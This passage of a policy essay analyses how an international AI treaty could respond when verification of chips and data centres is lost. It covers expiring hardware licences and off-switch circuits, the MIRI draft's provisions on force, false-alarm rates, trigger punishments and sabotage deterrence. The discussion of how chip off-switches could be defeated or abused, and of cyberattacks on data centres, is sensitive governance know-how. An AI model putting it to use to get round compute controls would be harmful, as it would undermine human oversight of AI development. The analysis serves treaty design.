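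He anticipated that the permanent members would refuse to give up their vetoes, and said they would keep them for any resolution about a particular state. This weakens the proposal, because the stronger inspection powers depend on just such a resolution. He says the Council would adopt it "automatically", but a permanent member could still block it, though only by openly breaking its own rule. Goldschmidt (2010) went further in Iran's case and proposed sanctions that would apply without another resolution if Iran made highly enriched uranium, separated plutonium or gave notice of leaving the treaty. He acknowledged that this had no precedent.

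Goldschmidt was still arguing for preventive rules in 2020, in *Dealing Preventively with NPT Withdrawal*. Ford, who summarises the proposal in the Fletcher Forum, concludes that governments have had ideas for deterring withdrawal. They may have lacked the incentive to adopt them, since a permanent member of the UN Security Council can imagine its own ally as the next case. Adopting such rules in an AI agreement would be even harder, because most of the world's AI chips are in two countries, and even a rule that named no country would in effect be about those two.

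His distinction between sensitive work and power plants also applies well to AI. The standard first response in an AI agreement could suspend training above a certain size and leave the chips that serve existing models running under inspection. A government could accept this response for a few weeks without admitting wrongdoing.

### Chips that stop by themselves

A response that could stall in a council could instead be built into the chips. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes licences that work as temporary digital passwords. Each unlocks a fixed amount of computing, after which the chip shuts down or slows until its operator obtains a new licence. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that a national regulator or treaty body issue the licences, so that it could pause large training runs by declining to renew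 them.

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, describes an off-switch that would be hard to defeat even for someone with the chip in a laboratory. Thousands of tiny circuits spread across the chip each control a small operation the chip needs. Each circuit generates a random number and sends it out. The licensing body signs the number with its secret key and returns it, and the circuit checks the signature and adds to its allowance. Every operation uses up some of the allowance, and the circuit stops when none is left. An old licence can't be reused because the number is new each time. An attacker would have to disable most of the circuits without damaging the ones next to them. Petrie estimates that 10,000 of these off-switch circuits would take up about 0.5% of an H100.

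The design relies on the chip's authorization running out because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip that is in an unknown place, shielded and disconnected from the internet. This makes it well suited to loss of access, since the cut in communication that raises suspicion would also disable a switch that needs a signal.

Scher and colleagues mention both types in their notes on withdrawal from the agreement. American and Chinese officials could install mutual kill switches that would let either country permanently shut down the other's chip clusters. Or every new chip could carry a lock that needs approval from several parties, who could withhold it if a country left. They also suggest moving important data centres to third countries, which could confiscate them. The draft itself includes none of these measures and keeps to what they call minimal deterrence methods.

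Using a permanent kill switch would have nearly the same effect as an attack, and a false alarm would destroy billions of dollars' worth of hardware. An expiring licence does no lasting damage, but it is easy to abuse. Anyone who can cut a rival's cables and jam its satellite links can block renewal until the licences expire and the chips shut off. The licensing body can also shut them off by not renewing the licences. If a chip needs approval from both Washington and Beijing, either can turn off the other's chips, and if one approval is enough, each can license itself. With five key holders, including neutral ones, any three of whom can renew, neither government could block the other or license itself alone. Petrie also suggests this kind of quorum, but to protect against theft of the keys.

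For cut links, he proposes licences that last for days, with new ones delivered by satellite or on a storage device carried to the site. Hand delivery is feasible because a full set of licences fits on a memory stick. If each of 10,000 chips has 1,000 circuits and each signature takes 64 bytes, the set takes up 640 megabytes. Choosing the duration is harder, as with the fourteen-day codes in the first section, because even three-day licences would let 10,000 H100s finish a run at the MIRI draft's limit.

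Petrie's design would also cause a problem in war, because the allowance goes back to zero whenever a chip loses power. A state under bombardment would need new licences for a whole data centre after every blackout before it could use the chips again. A government that expects its army to rely on AI may well refuse such chips, or keep its military ones outside the agreement.

Refusal would be less likely if an expired licence limited a chip instead of shutting it down. Scher and colleagues note that, with 2025 algorithms, training needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does. A chip whose licence ran out could therefore lose its fast links to other chips but keep working alone. Hospitals would keep their systems, and large training runs would stop. Harack and colleagues expect developers to learn to train well over slow connections, which would weaken this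 protection.

The hardware is not ready. Petrie's circuits are a design for future chips, meant mainly to withstand a secret private project with a billion dollars to spend. He calls defence against a state the "ambitious" case. Scher and Thiergart think a software update might add licences to today's chips, but that this is very unlikely to be secure against a state unless cameras or similar devices also guard the chips, and inspectors would need access for that anyway.

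The tools now in use only locate chips. Nvidia's tool covers more than 100,000 of its processors, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking*. The Chip Security Act, if it passes, would not let anyone disable a smuggled chip either. Bill Foster, a cosponsor, plans a stricter bill next year that would require each advanced processor to verify a licence before connecting (Infobae, *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear*, 2026).

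Nvidia and the Chinese government have both objected to much milder measures. In August 2025 Nvidia called hardware tracking and disabling features a "gift to hackers and hostile actors", and Tom's Hardware reported that Chinese regulators had summoned the company over suspected tracking in its H20 chips.

### Force under the MIRI draft

Article XII of the MIRI draft allows Protective Actions only if they are necessary, proportionate and a last resort, and meet the "credible evidence" test described earlier. They may target anyone, inside or outside the agreement. Except in emergencies, a party must first try measures such as trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council.

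The permitted means include cyberattacks that sabotage AI development, seizure of chip clusters, and military strikes on hardware or facilities. The acting state must limit harm to civilians where practical, and may not use the action to take territory or overthrow a government. It must publish a statement of its purpose, the activities and assets it is targeting, and the conditions under which it will stop. The action ends when the coalition certifies that the dangerous work has ceased, when the target verifiably gives up or destroys the assets, or when the acting state decides that the threat is over. The other parties promise not to retaliate. Afterwards the Executive Council reviews the action, and if it finds the action unnecessary or disproportionate, it can respond as it would to any other violation.

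Scher and colleagues spell this out, though similar agreements don't, because they think a clear threat deters better and clear conditions make abuse harder. The public statement is a good idea, since a state under attack would at least know how to end the attack. But the safeguards are weaker than they look. The acting state judges the evidence for itself. The emergency exception could cover nearly every case, because 100,000 unmonitored chips reach the draft's limit in seven hours. And if the review requires consensus, as a challenge inspection does, the United States or China could block a finding against itself.

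The article rests on the right to self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which applies to armed attacks. A training run is not an armed attack on any ordinary reading, so a state whose data centre had just been destroyed would probably not feel bound by its promise.

The precedents also count against using force to recover access. Scher and colleagues cite the air strikes on Iraq in 1998 and on Iran in June 2025. Iraq then barred inspectors from the country, and Iran barred them from the bombed sites.

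### The way back

A government that has cut off access often can't restore it without seeming to admit a breach. An agreement can help by stating that readmitting inspectors is not an admission and doesn't waive anyone's claims. The Cairo deal tried to make it similarly easy for Iran to restore access. Grossi said it reconciled Iran's obligations to the agency with its new law restricting cooperation, so Iran could have let inspectors back without repealing the law. But after Iran's report on its uranium, the two sides still had to negotiate how inspections would work, apparently with the approval of Iran's Supreme National Security Council. An AI agreement should set out the steps for restoring access and their dates in advance, so that a host only has to accept them.

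The inspectorate should examine the stored records before anyone repairs the equipment that holds them. If the numbered fingerprints continue unbroken through the gap, inspectors can rerun a sample of the work and treat the period as monitored. If some are missing, inspectors can calculate the most computation the chips could have done and record that figure as unverified. The unverified figure alone should not block a return to normal, because no host can prove that a file doesn't exist.

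Inspectors can re-count the chips quickly by checking a random sample. If the host has replaced 100 of 10,000 chips, checking 300 identities would find at least one substitute about 95% of the time, and if it has replaced 2,000, checking 30 would almost certainly be enough. Even if the sample missed a substitution of 100 chips, the removed chips would need more than nine months to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, which leaves time for a full count. Each chip should prove its identity with its secret key, since anyone can copy a printed serial number.

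Each response should then end on a condition that one official can check and report:

| Measure | Ends when |
|---|---|
| Chips powered down | The monitoring devices at the site pass a test |
| Matching suspension of data | The other side's data resume, on the same day |
| Sanctions | The inspectorate reports that the sample matches the register |
| Release from limits | The inspectorate makes the same report; training under the release stops, and the parties declare what they have trained |

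The Security Council has previously tied the end of sanctions to an official's report. Galbraith notes that in 1995 it set sanctions to end a fixed time after the secretary-general reported that Bosnia, Croatia and Serbia had signed the Dayton peace accords. Resolution 2231 likewise cancelled the old Iran resolutions once the IAEA's director general reported that Iran had taken certain steps. No further vote was needed, so nobody could hold back the relief to extract something else. Goldschmidt's extra inspection powers, by contrast, would last until the IAEA could conclude that a state had no undeclared nuclear material or activities. Iraq showed that reaching an honest conclusion of that kind can take a long time.

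If returning is easy, a state could repeatedly cut access, use the gap and come back. The model clause limits this by adding up losses of access over 90 days. A site that has exceeded its permitted gap could also return on stricter terms for a year, with half the usual allowance and a second independent link. A compliant host would lose little by accepting those terms, and the second link would leave it with fewer outages to explain.

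## Keeping a false alarm from restarting the race

Stricter terms for a returning site help only if the other parties are still keeping to the agreement when the site's link comes back. If they have already abandoned the agreement, an accidental outage could lead two governments to train forbidden models, each convinced that the other broke the agreement first.

### From a dead link to a race

Suppose a missile hits a substation in a country at war, and one of the country's data centres stops sending telemetry. A rival government outside the war decides that a breakout has begun. It drops its own limits, starts a large training run and skips the safety tests that would slow it down. The first country sees the rival's data centres running at full load, concludes that the rival had planned this, and starts a forbidden run of its own.

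War can cut monitoring links, as it did at Chornobyl and Zaporizhzhia. The evidence is mixed on whether a rival would then assume cheating. Washington and London took the gaps in Iraq's records as proof of concealment, but American officials never took Russia's suspension of New START as proof that Russia had exceeded the treaty's limits. They could still watch Russian missile bases by satellite. Satellites reveal much less about what chips are computing, so a rival might be more likely to assume cheating under an AI agreement.

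The idea that the rival would drop its limits is mostly conjecture. The United States answered Russia by withholding its own data, but it kept to the treaty's limits. A government might behave differently if it feared losing a race that could be over in weeks, but no AI agreement has existed to test this. The idea that developers would skip safety tests is also conjecture, though the incentive is clear, since two months of testing delays a developer by two months.

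*Arms Races and Cooperation* (Downs, Rocke and Siverson, 1985) lists deliberate misrepresentation, imperfect intelligence, problems of interpretation and problems of control as sources of uncertainty in arms races. In a false alarm, the rival's intelligence is imperfect because it doesn't know why the monitoring link failed, and the first country misinterprets the rival's reaction as a plan. A problem of control could also start the sequence, if a local commander unplugged the monitors without orders.

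A small fear can start a race between governments that both want to avoid one. Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, model two players who simultaneously decide whether to acquire new weapons. Each almost certainly prefers that neither does, but wants the weapons if it thinks the other will get them. There is a small chance that a player will arm whatever the other does, and under some conditions that chance leads both to arm with certainty.

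In an example with invented numbers, falling behind in a race costs a government 100 units, and racing costs it between 0 and 80, a figure only that government knows. It races if its cost of racing is less than 100 times the chance that its rival will race. Suppose 2% of governments would race regardless. Knowing this, every government whose cost is below 2 races as well, which raises the total to about 4%. Governments with costs below 4 then join them, and the total rises to 7%, then 11%, and so on until everyone races. If racing cost up to 160 units instead of 80, the total would settle at about 5%.

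Drafters can help by increasing the disadvantages of joining a race or reducing those of waiting. Baliga and Sjöström find that if players determined to arm are rare enough, players who can talk first may almost always avoid a race, even though nothing forces them to tell the truth. A clause could therefore forbid any party to release itself from the limits until the two leaders have spoken.

Lewis Richardson described arms races in 1919 with a pair of equations. Each state builds at a rate that depends on how threatened it feels by the other's weapons and how much its own population resists the expense. As Fearon points out, states in such models react automatically, without making any decisions. A clause that released every party from its limits whenever a verification link failed would make governments react just as automatically.

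### How often the rule would misfire

Suppose an agreement covers 100 sites, and each has a 1% chance every month of an innocent outage that outlasts the permitted gap. The chance that all 100 get through a month without one is 0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times, or about 37%. Some site therefore trips the rule in 63% of months. Requiring more evidence lowers the figure, but not as much as one might hope:

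| What the rule requires | Innocent chance per site each month | Some site trips it in a month | Some site trips it in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A long outage | 1% | 63% | Almost certain |
| A long outage and a refused visit | 0.1% | 10% | 70% |
| Both, and a satellite reading that contradicts the host | 0.01% | 1% | 11% |

Each site would have to average about 950 years between innocent episodes to bring the yearly figure below 10%. An agreement covering many sites will produce false alarms, so it has to survive them.

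How many false alarms an agreement should tolerate is a political question. Daley recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to police a nuclear test ban, while the United States wanted seven. Seismologists could not always tell a test from an earthquake, but each government chose its number by judging how much doubt it could accept. In an AI agreement, engineers could estimate how often monitoring links will fail, but only the parties can decide whether one false alarm a year is acceptable.

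If the rule deters cheating, a larger share of its alarms will be false. Suppose it prevents nine out of ten breakouts, so that the chance of one falls from 2% to 0.2% a month. A dead link with a likelihood ratio of 50 then raises the chance of a breakout to 9% instead of 50%. *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence* makes the same point about American demands for unambiguous evidence of Soviet compliance. When a system is reliable, an inspector has more reason to trust suspicious evidence, but also more reason to doubt that the other side would have risked a violation. An inspectorate could publish a yearly count of alarms and their causes to keep governments from mistaking a run of false alarms for a broken system.

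### When failures arrive together

The table assumes that sites fail independently, which stops being true in a war. Suppose 20 of the 100 sites are in a region where fighting breaks out. Each now has a 30% chance of a long outage, and danger on the roads keeps inspectors away from all 20, so the second condition adds no protection.

An official who still used the peacetime rate of 0.1% would calculate that six or more of those sites could trip the rule by chance in the same month only about once in 26 trillion months, and would conclude that somebody had cut them off on purpose. At the wartime rate, it is more likely than not that six or more would trip it in a given month. Strategic Air Command's officers faced a small version of this problem in 1961, when they believed their lines could not fail at the same time.

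Clustering also makes months without any alarms more common. If the 1% average came entirely from rare disasters that hit all 100 sites at once, alarms would occur in only one month in a hundred, but all 100 sites would raise them in that month. Governments can resolve doubts about one site by visiting it, but they could not visit 100, even without the MIRI draft's cap on challenge inspections.

Drafters could treat losses of access in one region over the same few days as a single event when weighing the evidence, but they should still add up the chips at all the affected sites. Twenty such sites with 10,000 H100s each could together reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about three and a half hours, if the developer could train across them. The inspectorate should therefore check the largest sites first and ask the host to show that the others are switched off.

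### Punishing a state that has done nothing

Economists first studied mistaken punishment in cartels, whose members agree to produce less so that prices stay high. In *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, Green and Porter (1984) assume that firms see the market price but not each other's output. A low price may mean that someone is secretly overproducing, or just that demand is weak. The firms agree on a trigger price. If the price falls below it, they all produce as much as they would without a cartel for a fixed time, and then resume cooperating.

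In the model nobody ever cheats, and every firm can work out that nobody has. The firms go through with the price war anyway, because if they ignored low prices, each would profit from overproducing. In one of Green and Porter's examples, the price has a 2.5% chance of falling below the trigger in any normal week, and a price war lasts ten weeks. The firms therefore average about one price war a year and spend a fifth of their time punishing each other. Green and Porter note that these figures are close to Porter's estimates for American rail freight in the 1880s.

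An AI agreement faces the same difficulty. If governments excuse every unexplained loss of access because the host is probably innocent, the rule deters nobody. They have to carry out the agreed response even in doubtful cases, so it should be mild enough for an innocent state to bear, and the agreement should set its length in advance.

A treaty does have two advantages over the cartel. Its parties can direct the response at one state, whereas the firms in the model can only lower the price for everyone. They can also investigate afterwards. A simple calculation shows how much that is worth. To deter a state from cheating, a penalty must satisfy

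penalty ≥ gain from cheating ÷ (chance that the rule catches a cheat − chance that it hits a compliant state)

At the smallest penalty that works, a compliant state's average loss from false alarms is

gain from cheating ÷ (likelihood ratio − 1)

The table sets the gain from one month's cheating at 100 units and reuses the invented percentages from earlier examples.

| Trigger | Catches a cheat | Hits a compliant state | Smallest penalty that deters | Average monthly loss for a compliant state |
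|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost link in peacetime | 50% | 1% | 204 | 2 |
| Lost link that the host fails to explain | 45% | 0.1% | 223 | 0.2 |
| Expulsion of inspectors | 10% | 0.1% | 1,010 | 1 |
| Lost link in wartime | 65% | 30% | 286 | 86 |

Letting hosts clear themselves reduces the losses from false alarms by about 90% and barely changes the penalty. In wartime, a compliant state would lose nearly as much from mistaken penalties as it could gain by cheating, and no government would sign such a deal. A wartime clause should therefore call for the host to show that its chips are off, and should not penalise the loss of access itself.

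The expulsion row illustrates an argument against mild responses. In a 1992 passage quoted in *green porter model and aps1986* (yyasuda, 2010), the economist David Pearce writes that a wider trigger with a less severe punishment usually loses efficiency because it is worse at telling good behaviour from bad. In the table, a compliant state loses half as much on average when only expulsions are punished as when every lost link is. But each penalty, including a mistaken one, has to be five times as large. A cartel can recover from a harsh price war, but the harshest responses to a suspected AI breakout can't be undone. A sensible compromise is to reserve the heavy penalties for deliberate acts and make even those reversible.

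The firms in Green and Porter's model also give up some profit in normal times to need fewer and shorter price wars. For AI, that suggests a looser limit on training compute. The model clause permits a gap in verification access of one-tenth the time a forbidden run would take. For 10,000 chips, raising the limit from 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ FLOP would lengthen that gap from seven hours to 29 days, and few innocent outages last that long. However, compliant states could then legally train larger and possibly dangerous models.

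People may not end a punishment on time. Experiments in *The Role of Information and Monitoring on Collusion* gave some support to Green and Porter's theory, in which price wars are temporary, but permanent price wars fitted the data better. A treaty should therefore not depend on governments deciding to end their responses. Each response could lapse on a stated date unless the inspectorate reports that access is still missing.

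### Forgiving and making amends

Tit-for-tat is a strategy for repeated dealings in which a player cooperates at first and then copies the other side's last move. It works well until someone makes a mistake. If one of two cooperating tit-for-tat players cheats by accident, the other retaliates, the first retaliates for that, and they can keep alternating until another accident stops them.

Wu and Axelrod (1995), in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, used tournaments, simulations and theory to compare ways to stop this. A generous player sometimes lets a violation pass. If each side forgives a third of the time, an accident leads to an average of two retaliations before the quarrel ends, compared with nine if they forgive only a tenth of the time. A contrite player accepts retaliation for its own mistake without hitting back. Wu and Axelrod found generosity highly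 effective against players who had not adapted to mistakes. Against players who had, contrition was even better, because it quickly restored cooperation without inviting exploitation.

Contrition would be easy to write into an agreement. A host whose link fails would temporarily accept an extra inspection or a second link, and promise not to treat either as a hostile act. The other parties would promise to end these measures once the host had complied. Generosity could mean excusing one outage per site each year, provided the unmonitored chips could not have come near the limit.

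Contrition works only if the party at fault knows that it made the mistake, as Wu and Axelrod's players do. A host usually knows when its own cable has failed. But if the inspectorate's receiver breaks, the host has done nothing wrong and so has no reason to make amends, which leaves generosity as the only remedy. The inspectorate should test its own equipment before it asks the host for anything.

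Timmermans (2021), in *Unbeatable cooperative strategies under noise*, found that the strategies that do best when players make mistakes are generally the most forgiving, but also easier to exploit. Raising the reward for cooperation made it easier for cooperative strategies to hold out. For an AI agreement, the reward might be shared safety research or access to chips, which a state would lose if it were caught cheating.

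A government that doubts its rival's sincerity can also match part of a concession. In *Tacit Bargaining and Arms Control*, Downs and Rocke simulated arms races in which each side reacted to the other's build-up. Under one strategy, "cautious reciprocity", a state answers a friendly gesture with a smaller one. If both sides have been adding ten missiles a year and one cuts its increase to six, the other cuts to eight. In an AI agreement, a rival that had stopped sharing its own data could resume sharing half of it when the host restored one of two links, and the rest after an inspection.

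Their simulations also assumed that each side has a moderately biased view of the other's behaviour, and they wrote that a larger bias "makes tacit bargaining almost impossible". That is a reason to have the inspectorate judge whether a gesture was real.

Political scientists disagree about whether punishment matters much at all. Abram Chayes, Antonia Chayes and others think that most states keep most of their treaties without any threat, and that violations usually come from vague wording, weak capacity or events nobody controls. On that view, talks and technical help work better than penalties. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (*Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, 1996) reply that states tend to sign treaties that require little of them. They compare this to a school orchestra that stops rehearsing but still makes few mistakes because it has switched to easier music.

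Agreements that require more need stronger enforcement. In one example, two countries would each charge tariffs of 100% without a treaty. A punishment lasting two periods is enough to support a 5% cut, but even a permanent punishment can't support a cut of more than about 37%. The punishment doesn't have to match the violation, as long as the violator loses at least as much as it gained by cheating.

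An agreement to stop training powerful AI would require a great deal of its members, so by this reasoning the penalties would have to be severe, and false alarms would then do more harm. It would be better to reduce the gain from cheating first. Every figure in the last two columns of the penalty table rises and falls with that gain, and a cheater gains much less from a site that can hide only a few hours of computing than from one that can hide a month.

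### Attacks that look like preparation

In the feared sequence, the missile was aimed at a substation and had nothing to do with AI. Nuclear strategists worry about a similar confusion. In *Escalation Through Entanglement*, Acton (2018) examines command, communication and warning systems that serve both nuclear and conventional forces. Early-warning satellites, for example, would detect a nuclear launch but can also help defend against conventional missiles. An enemy fighting a conventional war therefore has a good military reason to attack them, but the United States might take the attack as preparation for a nuclear strike. Acton calls this "misinterpreted warning".

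Acton also describes a "damage-limitation window". If a government expects to lose the systems it would need to limit the damage of a nuclear war, it may feel pressure to escalate while they still work. He told Ploughshares' *Why the Next Shooting War Could Go Nuclear* that Chinese or Russian concern about a preemptive strike on their nuclear forces could be an incentive to use nuclear weapons first "even if that concern is wrong".

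Both dangers could also arise with AI, though nobody has yet seen them there. The same fibre cable may carry a data centre's telemetry and an army's orders, and the same power station may supply both a radar and a data centre. An enemy that destroys either for ordinary military reasons also cuts off the inspectors' monitoring. A rival may then think it can sabotage the data centre now, but not after the host has moved the chips into a tunnel.

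Drafters can separate some of these systems in peacetime. The inspectorate's links should have their own power and run on cables that carry no military traffic. The parties could also promise not to attack monitoring equipment, much as Cold War treaties banned interference with satellites. That promise would not protect sites in a war with a state outside the agreement.

### Deterrence by sabotage

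*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, predicts that states will threaten each other's AI projects with or without a treaty. It argues that a superpower will not accept a large disadvantage, because a rival's AI would threaten its survival whether or not the rival kept control of it. The paper therefore expects states to disable threatening projects before they finish. It calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear standoff of mutual assured destruction.

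*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes the same arrangement as a "Threat of Sabotage" regime and says it may be the default. The sabotage could start with cyberattacks and tampering with models, and escalate to destroying data centres or chip supply chains. The threat alone might make countries restrain themselves.

Nuclear deterrence usually relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack, and a nuclear explosion is hard to miss. Under MAIM, a government would have to act before the dangerous system exists, based on its judgement of how close its rival is to building it. Critics doubt that governments could see enough to make that judgement, especially if developers spread training over many sites or need fewer chips. A treaty could help, because a declared rule about lost access gives both sides a clearer warning than a spy's guess about a rival's progress.

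Sabotage and monitoring would interfere with each other. A cyberattack on a data centre could knock out its telemetry along with its chips, and other parties that did not know about the attack might mistake the loss of data for a breakout. The agreement should therefore say that no party may rely on a loss of access that it caused. This rule would be hard to enforce because saboteurs rarely admit what they have done.

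The formula for choosing a response also applies to sabotage. Suppose, in the same invented units as before, that a cyberattack would prevent 300 units of harm if the breakout is real and cause 30 if it isn't. The attack is worth launching only if the chance of a breakout exceeds about 9%. In the wartime example the chance was 4%, so the attack would not be justified. Now suppose the victim takes the cyberattack for the opening of a larger war and retaliates, so that a mistaken attack causes 300 units of harm. The threshold rises to 50%. The victim's interpretation, which the attacker can't control, therefore matters as much as the quality of the evidence.

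### If someone else cuts the link

A government outside the agreement, or an armed group, might want to turn the two main powers against each other. If the loss of a single data link released both powers from their limits, an outsider could do this by cutting one cable. The Zaporizhzhia outages suggest that someone other than the state that promised the data can cut it off.

The more severe the automatic response to lost access, the more a saboteur gains by triggering it. Drafters can reduce this incentive by requiring evidence of the host's own conduct, such as a refused visit or a false statement, before any response that harms the host. It is harder for an outsider to make a government turn inspectors away than to break a cable.

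### The cost of waiting

Every precaution against false alarms also helps a real cheat. If its rivals spend ten days on telephone calls and repairs, 100,000 unmonitored H100s will finish a third of a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in that time. Daley writes that a regime that detects a run only after someone has trained and copied the model provides "information, not a warning".

How patient a rule should be depends partly on the kind of state it is meant for. *Treaty Verification with an Uncertain Partner* (Weissenberger, 1991) models a party that doesn't know whether its partner is a determined violator, a complier or a state that would cheat only if it expected to get away with it. If the partner is a complier, false alarms only do harm. The rule can change the behaviour of the third type, which too much patience would tempt to cheat. A determined violator will cheat anyway, so against it the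 rule is useful only if it gives early warning.

Much of the disagreement about patience is over whether a short lead would last. If a state that finishes ten days early gains only ten days, its rivals lose little by checking an alarm before they react. If the first powerful system could quickly build its successors and lock in the advantage, ten days might decide the race, and a government that believed this would refuse to wait. Daley thinks states are most likely to want mutual warning when neither can be sure that a temporary lead will become permanent.

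Rivals can shorten their lag by preparing for a large training run while they check whether the alarm is real. If the checks take ten days, and assembling the data and clearing the chips also takes ten, a rival that does both at once can start on day ten instead of day twenty. The host might take secret preparations as proof of a plot, so the rival should announce them, carry them out in front of inspectors and stop when access returns.

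If the rival starts a run, the agreement should release it only from the size limit. The rival should still have to test the model for dangerous behaviour, even though testing takes time. Otherwise a false alarm would lead to a larger model and also remove the checks that might reveal whether it was safe.
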